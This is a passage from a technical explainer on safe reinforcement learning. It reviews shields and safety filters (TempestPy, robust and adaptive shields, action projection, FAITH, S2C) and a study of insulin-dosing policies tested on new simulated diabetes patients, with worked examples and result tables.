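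Even with a correct model, TempestPy can allow an action whose risk is above the threshold, because sometimes every available action is. If rain raised the detour's risk to 0.06 and the model included this, both routes would be over the threshold. TempestPy falls back to the least risky action in such cases, so the robot would take the detour.

### Results in MiniGridSafe

Pranger and Könighofer tested TempestPy in MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. They trained PPO with and without a pre-shield and averaged five runs per setting.

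In the first environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction the tile tilted. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high reward early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

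In the second environment, an opponent patrolled a fixed route. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent could make the worst possible move at any time. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the opponent kept capturing it. PPO apparently couldn't learn to avoid the opponent by trial and error in the time it had, so the shield improved task performance as well as safety.

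These are close to ideal conditions for a shield. MiniGridSafe generates the model directly from the environment, so the slip rates are exactly right.

### Small risks that add up

TempestPy calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. The agent doesn't have to, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed the threshold even if the model is perfect.

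A robot might face a row of ten slippery tiles beside lava. At each tile, it can walk on, with a 0.04 chance of slipping into the lava, or step away to safe ground. A shield that blocks only actions with a risk above 0.05 allows all ten steps, but a robot that tries to walk the whole row has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ chance of falling in, or about 34 per cent.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relative shields of Jansen and colleagues have the same weakness. It also proves that for any risk limit between 0 and 1, no shield can handle every problem perfectly. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right corridor. In each corridor, a risky action always leads to lava and a safe one never does, and the limit on total risk is 0.5.

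A policy that takes the risky action on only one side, left or right, has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it on both sides always ends in lava. When the robot is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows the risky action on both sides, it permits the deadly policy, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable one. This conflict doesn't arise when the limit is zero, so the water tank's shield can have both properties.

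Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere and keeps a running total of the extra risk taken. On the ten tiles with a total limit of 0.05, the first step uses 0.04, and the shield blocks the second because it would bring the total to 0.078. But in the coin example, it allows the risky action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other corridor and is always safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield with zero tolerance for risk.

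A better compromise is to decide in advance which risks to permit, for instance by permitting the risky action on the left and never on the right. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what agents have tried, and add a permission only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. These shields are safe and much less restrictive. But they can require a large number of records, and permitting useless actions early can use up the allowed risk, leaving too little to permit better actions later.

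### Robust shields for uncertain slip rates

The designer in the lava example could estimate the slip rate from test steps, but small samples are unreliable. If the true rate is 0.10, the designer has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at most one slip in 20 steps. The estimate would then be 0.05 or less, and the shield would allow the short path.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range and computes the shield for the worst values in it. After 20 steps without a slip, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of slipping still reaches 0.17, so a robust shield blocks the path. Bringing the upper end below 0.05 would take 72 steps without a slip. The paper's full method needs more data because it must keep the chance of any error in the whole model below 5 per cent.

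The agent also receives a risk budget and must divide it among the possible next states in advance. In the coin example, it could assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The division gives the shield the information that an ordinary shield lacks. Under some technical assumptions, the shield then allows exactly the policies that are safe for the whole range of probabilities.

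The method assumes a simulator that can try every action in every state many times. It also requires either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each, because a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. The experiments covered a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman, each in two variants, with three seeds and 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair.

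Shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when they had a small or moderate number of samples, although their rewards were often high. The robust shields met that level and earned less reward at first, but their results approached those of a shield with the true model as the number of samples increased. On one Pacman variant, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails one time in ten would pass all 15 about a fifth of the time.

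### A shield that learns its model during training

Nobody can place a real robot at the edge of a lava field thousands of times to collect data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates transition probabilities from the agent's own training instead. It assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its range for each probability and recomputes the shield. The shield allows actions with at most a 5 per cent worst-case chance of a violation in the next 100 steps. If there are none, it allows actions whose worst-case chance is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

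At the start the ranges are so wide that almost everything looks dangerous. A strict shield then keeps the agent away from places it would have to visit to learn that they are safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues have the agent take a random action 5 per cent of the time, with the shield off for that action. When they left the shield on for random actions too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

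Each experiment ran 100 times. In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 30.4 but crashed in 99 per cent of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced crashes to 4 per cent and reward to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities had a similar crash rate and earned 19.9, so imprecise estimates reduced reward by more than half. In an aircraft task, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe even with a shield. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly relied on its fallback.

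The shield is also sensitive to how far ahead it looks. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, and the other earns more but can end in an accident. The table shows the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6; 40.1% | 24.6; 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.6; 40.1% | 19.4; 13.2% |
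| 75 | 9.6; 40.1% | 13.6; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.1; 0.0% | 8.3; 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.1; 0.0% | 1.2; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead is no better than having no shield, while one that looks 100 steps ahead prevents every accident. Near the gravity well, safety improves gradually as the shield looks further ahead, and each improvement lowers the reward.

The time between updates also affects reward and safety. In a task where an ant had to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to a reward of −10.7, with 9.7 per cent of episodes unsafe. Updating every 1,500 episodes led to a reward of 6.2, with 3.7 per cent unsafe. Frequent updates may give the agent too little time to adapt, because each one changes which actions it is allowed to take. But in another environment the agent earned more reward with more frequent updates, and no interval was best in every environment.

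### Too many states, or the wrong one

Finding the exact risks requires a calculation for every state of the model, and the number of states grows very quickly as objects are added. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 possible positions. With three moving obstacles, there are 100 million combinations of positions. Adding 20 coins that the robot may or may not have collected multiplies this by about a million.

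The coins don't affect safety, so the model can omit them. Jansen and colleagues did this in their experiments, and their reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. But moving obstacles have to stay in the model. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that TempestPy handles only small state spaces, because it stores every state individually. They plan to add a more compact representation.

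Changing the safety rule normally means recomputing the shield, which can take too long when a robot has just discovered an obstacle. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute a separate shield for each possible rule beforehand and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves. This was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. Their robot stays safe in unknown territory by treating everything beyond its sensors' range as unsafe. The method covers only absolute rules, not rules that tolerate some risk.

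The shield also has to look up the right state. With TempestPy, the user normally writes a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model. If a faulty sensor places the robot one tile further from the lava than it really is, the shield looks up the risk for the wrong tile and may allow a step into the lava, even if the slip rates are accurate. MiniGridSafe avoids this problem because the environment and the model use the same states. A robot that relies on cameras and noisy position estimates can't avoid it this way.

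### ProSh's learned shield

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that does not use a model. It trains one neural network to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and another to choose the action with the lowest estimate, called the backup action. The main policy receives as input a risk budget, the expected future cost it may still incur.

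The shield adjusts the probabilities of the policy's actions. Suppose the budget is 5, the policy's choice has an expected cost of 8, and the backup action has an expected cost of 2. If we ignore discounting, the shield uses the backup action half the time, which brings the average down to 5. Unlike Sauté, the shield limits only the average cost.

ProSh guarantees that the expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the cost estimates for any state and action. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. The largest error is also very hard to measure when there are infinitely many states. The proof that ProSh can reach the best reward covers only environments without randomness.

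In practice, ProSh did much better than the bound suggests. In tests on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a short initial phase on the two Circle tasks. On the harder Goal tasks, its average cost settled below the limit of 5, but the spread across seeds extended above it. CPO earned more reward than ProSh on both Goal tasks but kept exceeding the limit, while PPO with Sauté was safe but earned almost no reward.

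## Correcting unsafe actions in continuous control

A robot on a grid has only a few possible actions, so a shield can check each one and block the dangerous ones. A motor accepts any torque within a range, so a program can replace an unsafe torque with the nearest safe one instead of just blocking it. Researchers call this correction action projection and the program a safety filter. Projection changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires, but it can also leave the policy unable to learn that its choice was bad.

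### The nearest safe action

At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If the policy proposes action u in state s, the filter executes the action a that solves

minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to a ∈ A(s)

Here A(s) is the set of safe actions. A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so the filter doesn't change it. If the set is convex, meaning it has no dents or gaps, there is exactly one nearest safe action.

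With a single linear limit, the corrected action is easy to calculate. Suppose a robot with two motors must keep a₁ + a₂ at or below 1, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The sum is 1 too high, so the filter subtracts half of the excess from each value and executes (0.5, 0.5).

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) introduced one of the first projection methods for deep reinforcement learning. Its safety layer learns from recorded data how an action will change a safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall. The layer treats this relationship as linear in the action and uses a formula to correct the policy's output. Its predictions can be wrong because they are learned.

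Stricter filters compute A(s) from a model of the robot, using known limits on the model's error. Like the water tank's shield, they accept an action only if the robot can stay safe afterwards.

### Inside the environment or inside the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The first makes the filter part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter changes it if necessary, and the agent learns from the resulting reward. This works with any learning algorithm. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy network, so training also has to calculate how the executed action would change if the proposed action changed.

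Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs. The designs are equivalent for some algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO with the same kind of random policy and state-based value network. In either design, A2C receives the same states and rewards and adjusts the probabilities of the same proposals, so every update is identical. In the experiments, plain A2C had exactly the same returns in both designs on all four tasks.

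The designs differ when the policy is deterministic, meaning it outputs a single action for each state. TD3, a common algorithm of this type, trains a network called a critic to estimate the future reward of each action. It then moves the policy's action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

### Two proposals, one action

Suppose that safe actions are at most 1, and that executing action a is worth −(a − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5. The filter turns proposals of 1.5 and 3 into the same action, 1, and both earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The last two columns show the slope that the policy follows in each design:

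| Proposal | Executed | Value | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.6 | −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 × 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 × 0 = 0 |

When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposed action above 1. Its gradient is zero there, so a policy that proposes 3 gets no signal about which way to change its proposal.

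When the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. If the policy proposes 3 and the filter reduces it to 1, the critic's slope at 1 is −1, which correctly indicates that a lower action would be better. But lowering the proposal from 3 to 2.9 still leads to an executed action of 1, so the filter's slope is zero. The policy's gradient is the product of these two slopes, so it is also zero, and the policy gets no signal to lower its proposal.

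With several motors, only part of the gradient vanishes. Suppose the limit is a₁ ≤ 1 and the policy outputs (3, 0.4). A small change to a₂ changes the executed action, but a small change to a₁ doesn't, so the policy can improve only a₂. In general, the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. At a corner, where two limits apply, it can lose both components.

Aliasing harms the second design more because the filter itself makes the gradient exactly zero. In the first design, how close the gradient gets to zero depends on how accurate the critic is. A neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat region, so a slightly inaccurate critic may leave enough slope for the policy to start changing again.

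### Masking, replacement and projection in 2022

Researchers noticed problems with projection before this theory existed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two alternatives. Replacement, a post-shield, replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one or the output of a backup controller. Masking, a pre-shield, offers only safe actions. For continuous actions, the paper's version of masking shrinks the full range to fit the safe range. If actions run from −3 to 3 and the safe ones from −1 to 1, a choice of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and a choice of 3 becomes 1. Different choices still produce different actions, so there is no aliasing. However, the safe set must be a box with the same centre as the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

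They tested the three methods with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. All three prevented every violation, while the unfiltered agents still had violations after training converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer corrections than projection.

Aliasing may be one reason. Projection makes proposing 3 exactly as good as proposing 1, whereas random replacement swaps 3 for a random safe action, which is usually worse than a well-chosen one. If safe actions in the toy problem run from −1 to 1, a random one is worth about −0.58 on average, compared with −0.25 for an action of 1 and 0 for the best action. The agent therefore gains more from proposing good safe actions itself under random replacement than under projection.

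The results also depended on which action the program recorded for learning. If the policy proposes 3 and the filter executes 1, the program can record either. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. PPO is designed for data from the current policy, which may have been very unlikely to choose the replacement action. For both methods, recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward after each correction gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. This also outperformed the average unfiltered agent.

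Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable filter. They found that it gave weaker results, that small numerical errors could make the optimisation problem unsolvable, and that actions at the edge of the safe set often left fewer safe actions for the next step. Their evidence came from two small tasks in which staying safe and doing well mostly require the same behaviour.

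### Three ways to restore the gradient

The penalty works because it differs between proposals that lead to the same action. A common choice is w‖u − a‖², where w is a weight. In the toy problem, the penalty is then 0.25w for a proposal of 1.5 and 4w for a proposal of 3, so the critic's estimate rises as proposals move back towards the safe set.

A penalty in the reward doesn't fix the second design, because the filter's zero slope still blocks the gradient. Earlier researchers added the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, which bypasses the filter. This moves proposals only to the edge of the safe set, because the added term covers only the current correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties for each proposal. Training with this critic can move the policy deeper into the safe set if that will avoid later corrections.

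They tested the remedies with TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs each. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal. In the energy task, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump in a building. The table gives average returns, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, penalty | Policy, plain | Policy, added loss | Policy, second critic |
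|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. Both remedies for that design helped on every task. The added loss worked best on the navigation task, where the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set. The table slightly overstates how well all the remedies perform, since it shows each one's result at the best of four values of w.

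The penalty weight w can matter greatly. On the pendulum, raising w from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. With A2C on the navigation task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce corrections.

Putting the filter in the policy also made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower, because it requires differentiating through the optimisation problem. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the plain filter in the environment a strong baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. However, this approach can leave the policy heavily dependent on the filter. On the quadrotor, the filter corrected about 194 actions per episode without a penalty, and 46 with a penalty weight of 2.

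### A perfect filter leaves the optimum unchanged

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter doesn't have to limit how well an agent can perform, though many researchers have assumed it does. If an agent trains with a perfect filter in its environment and finds the best policy there, that policy gets as much reward, when run through the same filter, as the best policy that never becomes unsafe.

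A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. The agent can therefore execute every safe action by proposing it and can't execute any unsafe one, so choosing the best proposal is the same as choosing the best safe action. It doesn't matter which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the filter doesn't have to use projection.

The theorem also assumes that:

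- every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever
- the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time
- rewards are bounded.

The second property of a perfect filter is the hardest to achieve. If actions up to 1 are safe but a cautious filter blocks everything above 0.6, an agent whose best action is 0.9 loses reward however long it trains. A perfect filter requires knowing the largest possible set of safe states. Exact methods for computing this set become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the robots in Oh and colleagues' experiments had at least 40 sensor readings.

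The theorem is compatible with action aliasing because it concerns the best policy, not how an algorithm finds it. In the toy problem, the best action is still 0.5 after the filter is added, but a deterministic policy that starts at 3 may never move. Oh and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that converges on every ordinary problem of this kind will converge on the filtered one, though they leave the speed of learning to future work. This result applies to methods such as Q-learning with a table, which keep trying every action and so can't get stuck on a flat region. Deep reinforcement learning generally has no such guarantee.

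The experiments used the Car robot in modified versions of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks, with SAC as the learning algorithm. They compared two filters, both built from a learned backup policy. The first simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action if the robot can stop safely. The second uses a neural network's less reliable estimate of whether the robot is still safe.

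The simulating filter prevented every violation in all five seeds on both tasks. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered one. On the Circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

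These results support the theorem, but the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Training the backup policy took another 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same robot and dangers, but to train it would need a simulator in which crashes are harmless.

### FAITH and the strength of a learned filter

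Several recent methods accept that the filter will be imperfect and train the policy through it anyway. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the optimisation problem with a neural network that outputs a correction directly. A safety critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter network learns to minimise

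‖a − u‖² + λ · max(0, predicted harm + margin)

so it balances small corrections against safety. PPO then trains the task policy through the filter, using only the ordinary reward. If no action is safe, the same formula favours the least harmful one, whereas an ordinary projection would have no solution.

Here λ determines how strongly the filter corrects unsafe actions. Suppose again that actions up to 1 are safe, that the predicted harm is a − 1, and that the margin is zero. With λ = 2, the filter corrects a proposal of 1.5 to 1, but a proposal of 3 only to 2. Correcting 3 to 1 requires a λ of at least 4. If λ is too small, a policy that gains reward from unsafe actions can therefore learn to propose more extreme ones.

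Zhang and colleagues tested this on a point that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre while its reward pulled it towards 2 units away. They also tested the Car robot's Circle task, with three seeds for each version. The safety figures are the percentage of episodes without a violation:

| Version | Point: return | Point: safe | Car: return | Car: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
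| Policy trained without the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| Half the maximum λ | −220.5 | 99.99% | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | −208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |
| Twice the maximum λ | −221.4 | 100% | 17.9 | 100% |

On the point task, halving λ had almost no effect, but halving it again made nearly every episode unsafe. Doubling the original λ reduced reward only slightly, so it is much safer to set λ too high than too low.

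With the full λ, FAITH's return on the point task was within 1 per cent of the exact solution's, so an imperfect filter doesn't necessarily reduce reward by much. But this depended on the data used to train the filter. Zhang and colleagues sometimes let a backup policy control the robot, so that the safety critic could learn from more cautious behaviour. Without this data, the average safety rate on the point task fell to 84 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across seeds.

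FAITH also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area. With FAITH, the robot stayed outside the area in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 episodes and earned 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's return. The unfiltered policy stayed outside in 80 per cent of episodes. A simpler filter, which treated the robot as a point moving at the commanded speed, was equally safe but earned 90 per cent of the return. Part of FAITH's advantage may come from training the policy with its filter, since the simpler filter corrected a policy trained without one.

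When Zhang and colleagues pushed the robot at the start of each episode, FAITH's safety rate fell to 85 per cent, about the same as the best version of the simpler filter. Its return was about 30 per cent lower, because it often let the robot fall over to keep it away from the protected area. They also ran the controller on a real humanoid but didn't measure how often it stayed safe.

### Adding a filter only after training

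Adding a filter to a policy that has already been trained can greatly reduce its performance. In the table above, training the Car's policy without its filter cut the return by more than half. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more extensively in a game between two four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field first. In the asymmetric version, one attacks and the other defends until time runs out. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

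Their method, S2C, first trains a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tries to cause failures. It then trains the game policy with that filter in the environment and keeps the same filter for deployment. They compared S2C with four methods trained without a filter, and tested each of those with and without S2C's filter added afterwards. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding it:

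| Training method | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End episode at a violation | 56 → 51 | 84 → 88 | 68 → 46 | 70 → 69 |
| Fixed penalty | 53 → 54 | 76 → 89 | 51 → 42 | 69 → 77 |
| CPO | 38 → 41 | 65 → 84 | 22 → 31 | 47 → 71 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37 → 45 | 69 → 92 | 63 → 50 | 68 → 76 |
| S2C, filter throughout | 77 | 90 | 78 | 88 |

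The added filter improved safety in seven of the eight comparisons, but never brought a method close to S2C's win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupt their play. They emphasise the symmetric game, where the filter changed win rates by at most about 7 percentage points. But in the asymmetric game, three of the four methods lost between 10 and 22 points, and the one that lost the most became no safer.

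S2C's own filter is imperfect, since about one episode in ten still included a violation. Wu and colleagues prove that with perfect filters, neither player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, but they have no such guarantee for learned filters. They also tested S2C only with the filter it trained with, so the results don't show how well a policy would perform if an engineer later updated its filter.

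In trials against a human, a real robot running S2C scored in seven of ten attacks and broke a safety rule in two. The best of the other methods, which ran without a filter, scored in five and broke a rule in four. With only ten attacks each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

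## Safe policies tested on new diabetes patients

Most of the experiments so far tested a policy on the same robot it had trained on. A policy that recommends insulin has to work for people whose bodies respond differently. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies on one simulated diabetes patient and tested them on others. Blood sugar control was clearly worse on the new patients, and a shield that forecasts each patient's blood sugar recovered part of the loss.

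### Keeping glucose between 70 and 180

Insulin is a hormone that lowers glucose, the sugar in the blood. In the simulator, patients with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, while patients with type 2 make some but respond to it weakly. High glucose does most of its damage slowly, but very low glucose is an emergency. Each dose keeps working for hours, so several doses close together can lower glucose dangerously.

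Every five minutes, the policy can recommend an insulin dose, a meal, both or neither. It receives 14 numbers, including a glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time and size of the next planned meal. It gets no direct information about how strongly the patient responds to insulin.

The cost rises when glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and it rises faster below the range than above it. A steady reading of 50 mg/dL has a cost of 1.19 per step, while a steady 200 has a cost of 0.14, although both are 20 outside the range. The cost limit of 100 per simulated day is fairly loose, since a patient who stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would still be within it.

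Kwon and colleagues therefore judge the policies by clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180. The risk index gives each reading G a score and averages the scores:

risk = 10 · f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

The score is zero at about 112, roughly 8 at 70 and 180, and roughly 22 at 50 and 250, so a reading 20 below the range counts about as much as one 70 above it.

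### One training patient and nine new ones

The study combined eight algorithms with three kinds of treatment (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the 72 combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained policies on one virtual patient with three seeds, then ran them on nine other patients for seven simulated days.

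In the table, RCPO is another method with an adjustable penalty. CUP and FOCOPS constrain the policy update, as CPO does. Each cell shows the result for the training patients, then for the new ones.

| Method | Time in range (%) | Risk index |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 → 75.2 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 → 74.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| RCPO | 83.0 → 74.1 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| CPO | 87.3 → 76.7 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
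| CUP | 89.4 → 77.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 → 75.4 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 → 74.5 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7 → 38.8 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

PCPO failed even on its training patients. With the other seven methods, new patients spent two to three fewer hours a day in the safe range than the training patients did, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe results. All seven methods met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new ones.

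Training on a single patient is an extreme test. A designer with 30 virtual patients would normally train on many of them, which might narrow the gap.

### Why the multiplier doesn't transfer

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers patient A's glucose by 45 and patient B's by 75. A policy trained on A learns to give two units at a reading of 200, which brings A down to a healthy 110. The same dose brings B down to 50.

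A's data contains no sign of this. If A easily stays within the cost limit, the multiplier λ falls to zero, even though the same policy is dangerous for B. If A needs a penalty, the right λ depends on A's trade-off between reward and cost, which differs from B's.

The finished policy also doesn't contain λ, so no penalty rises when B's glucose starts to fall. CPO has the same problem, because its cost predictions all come from A's data. A stricter limit in training might make the policy more cautious, but the designer would have to guess how much the next patient will differ from A.

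### Forecasting two hours ahead

The shield works on the finished policy without retraining it. Its model of the patient, BA-NODE, learns from simulated glucose records. It contains several neural networks that each turn a patient's recent history into a possible glucose curve. For a new patient, the program finds the weighted sum of these curves that best fits the patient's recent readings. It then uses the same weights to forecast glucose after each possible action.

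What the shield does depends on the current reading:

1. Below 60, it steers the policy towards emergency carbohydrates and away from insulin, without using a forecast.
2. Between 60 and 80, it pauses the forecast check, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.
3. At 80 or above, it combines the policy's most probable insulin doses with every meal size and forecasts the result of each combination. It marks a combination as unsafe if glucose would fall below 80 or rise above a threshold set somewhat under 180.

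The shield then subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each unsafe action's probability, and the policy chooses again from the adjusted probabilities. With the smallest penalty, an unsafe action that had a 70 per cent chance of being chosen drops to about 1.5 per cent if all the alternatives are safe. The replacement is therefore usually the action with the next-highest probability under the original policy, but an unsafe action remains possible.

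A separate rule needs no forecast. While glucose is between 70 and 180, the shield penalises all but the two lowest dose levels.

### Gains of 14 points, and of less than one

Kwon and colleagues summarise the benefit as a 13 to 14 per cent gain in time in range for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. These are percentage points, and they apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO rose from 81.5 to 95.1 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian from 78.8 to 93.0. The table gives the change in percentage points for every method:

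| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The shield did little for PCPO because the policy gave it few good actions to choose from. In patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose fluctuate more under PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose suddenly but may prevent a worse outcome.

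The averages hide at least one bad run. Without a pump, the shield cut CPO's average rate of low-glucose events from 16.5 to 9.7 per cent, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 16.6 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if one seed had a rate of about 29 per cent and the other two were close to zero.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. The gains in the table average 7.8 points for CPO and 8.9 for PPO-Lagrangian across the three treatments. In a separate experiment, which also assumed that patients followed every accepted recommendation, the gains were only 3.5 and 5.6 points. They stayed about the same when patients followed only half of the recommendations.

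A simpler shield, based on the fixed safety rules in commercial insulin pumps, usually made overall control worse. With CPO and type 1 diabetes, however, it cut low-glucose events from 12.4 to 1.8 per cent, while the forecasting shield cut them to 5.5 per cent. The simpler shield also raised high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent. The forecasting shield has the better risk index, but the simpler one protects more against low glucose, which is the more urgent danger.

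### When the forecaster meets a new patient

The forecaster can fail on unfamiliar patients for the same reason the policy can. Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield approves keeps glucose at or above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that, with the same probability, the forecast never exceeds actual glucose by more than 10, the gap between the shield's threshold of 80 and the danger line of 70.

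In the main accuracy test, the forecasts were off by only 2.8 mg/dL on average, so 10 seems ample. An appendix gives much larger average errors for unseen test patients:

| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2, pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2, no pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error is larger than the margin. If a forecast for a child with type 1 diabetes is 30 too high, the shield can approve a dose that is forecast to lower glucose to 80 but will actually lower it to 50. The theorem still holds, but its guaranteed probability may be too low to be useful. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the errors by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes.

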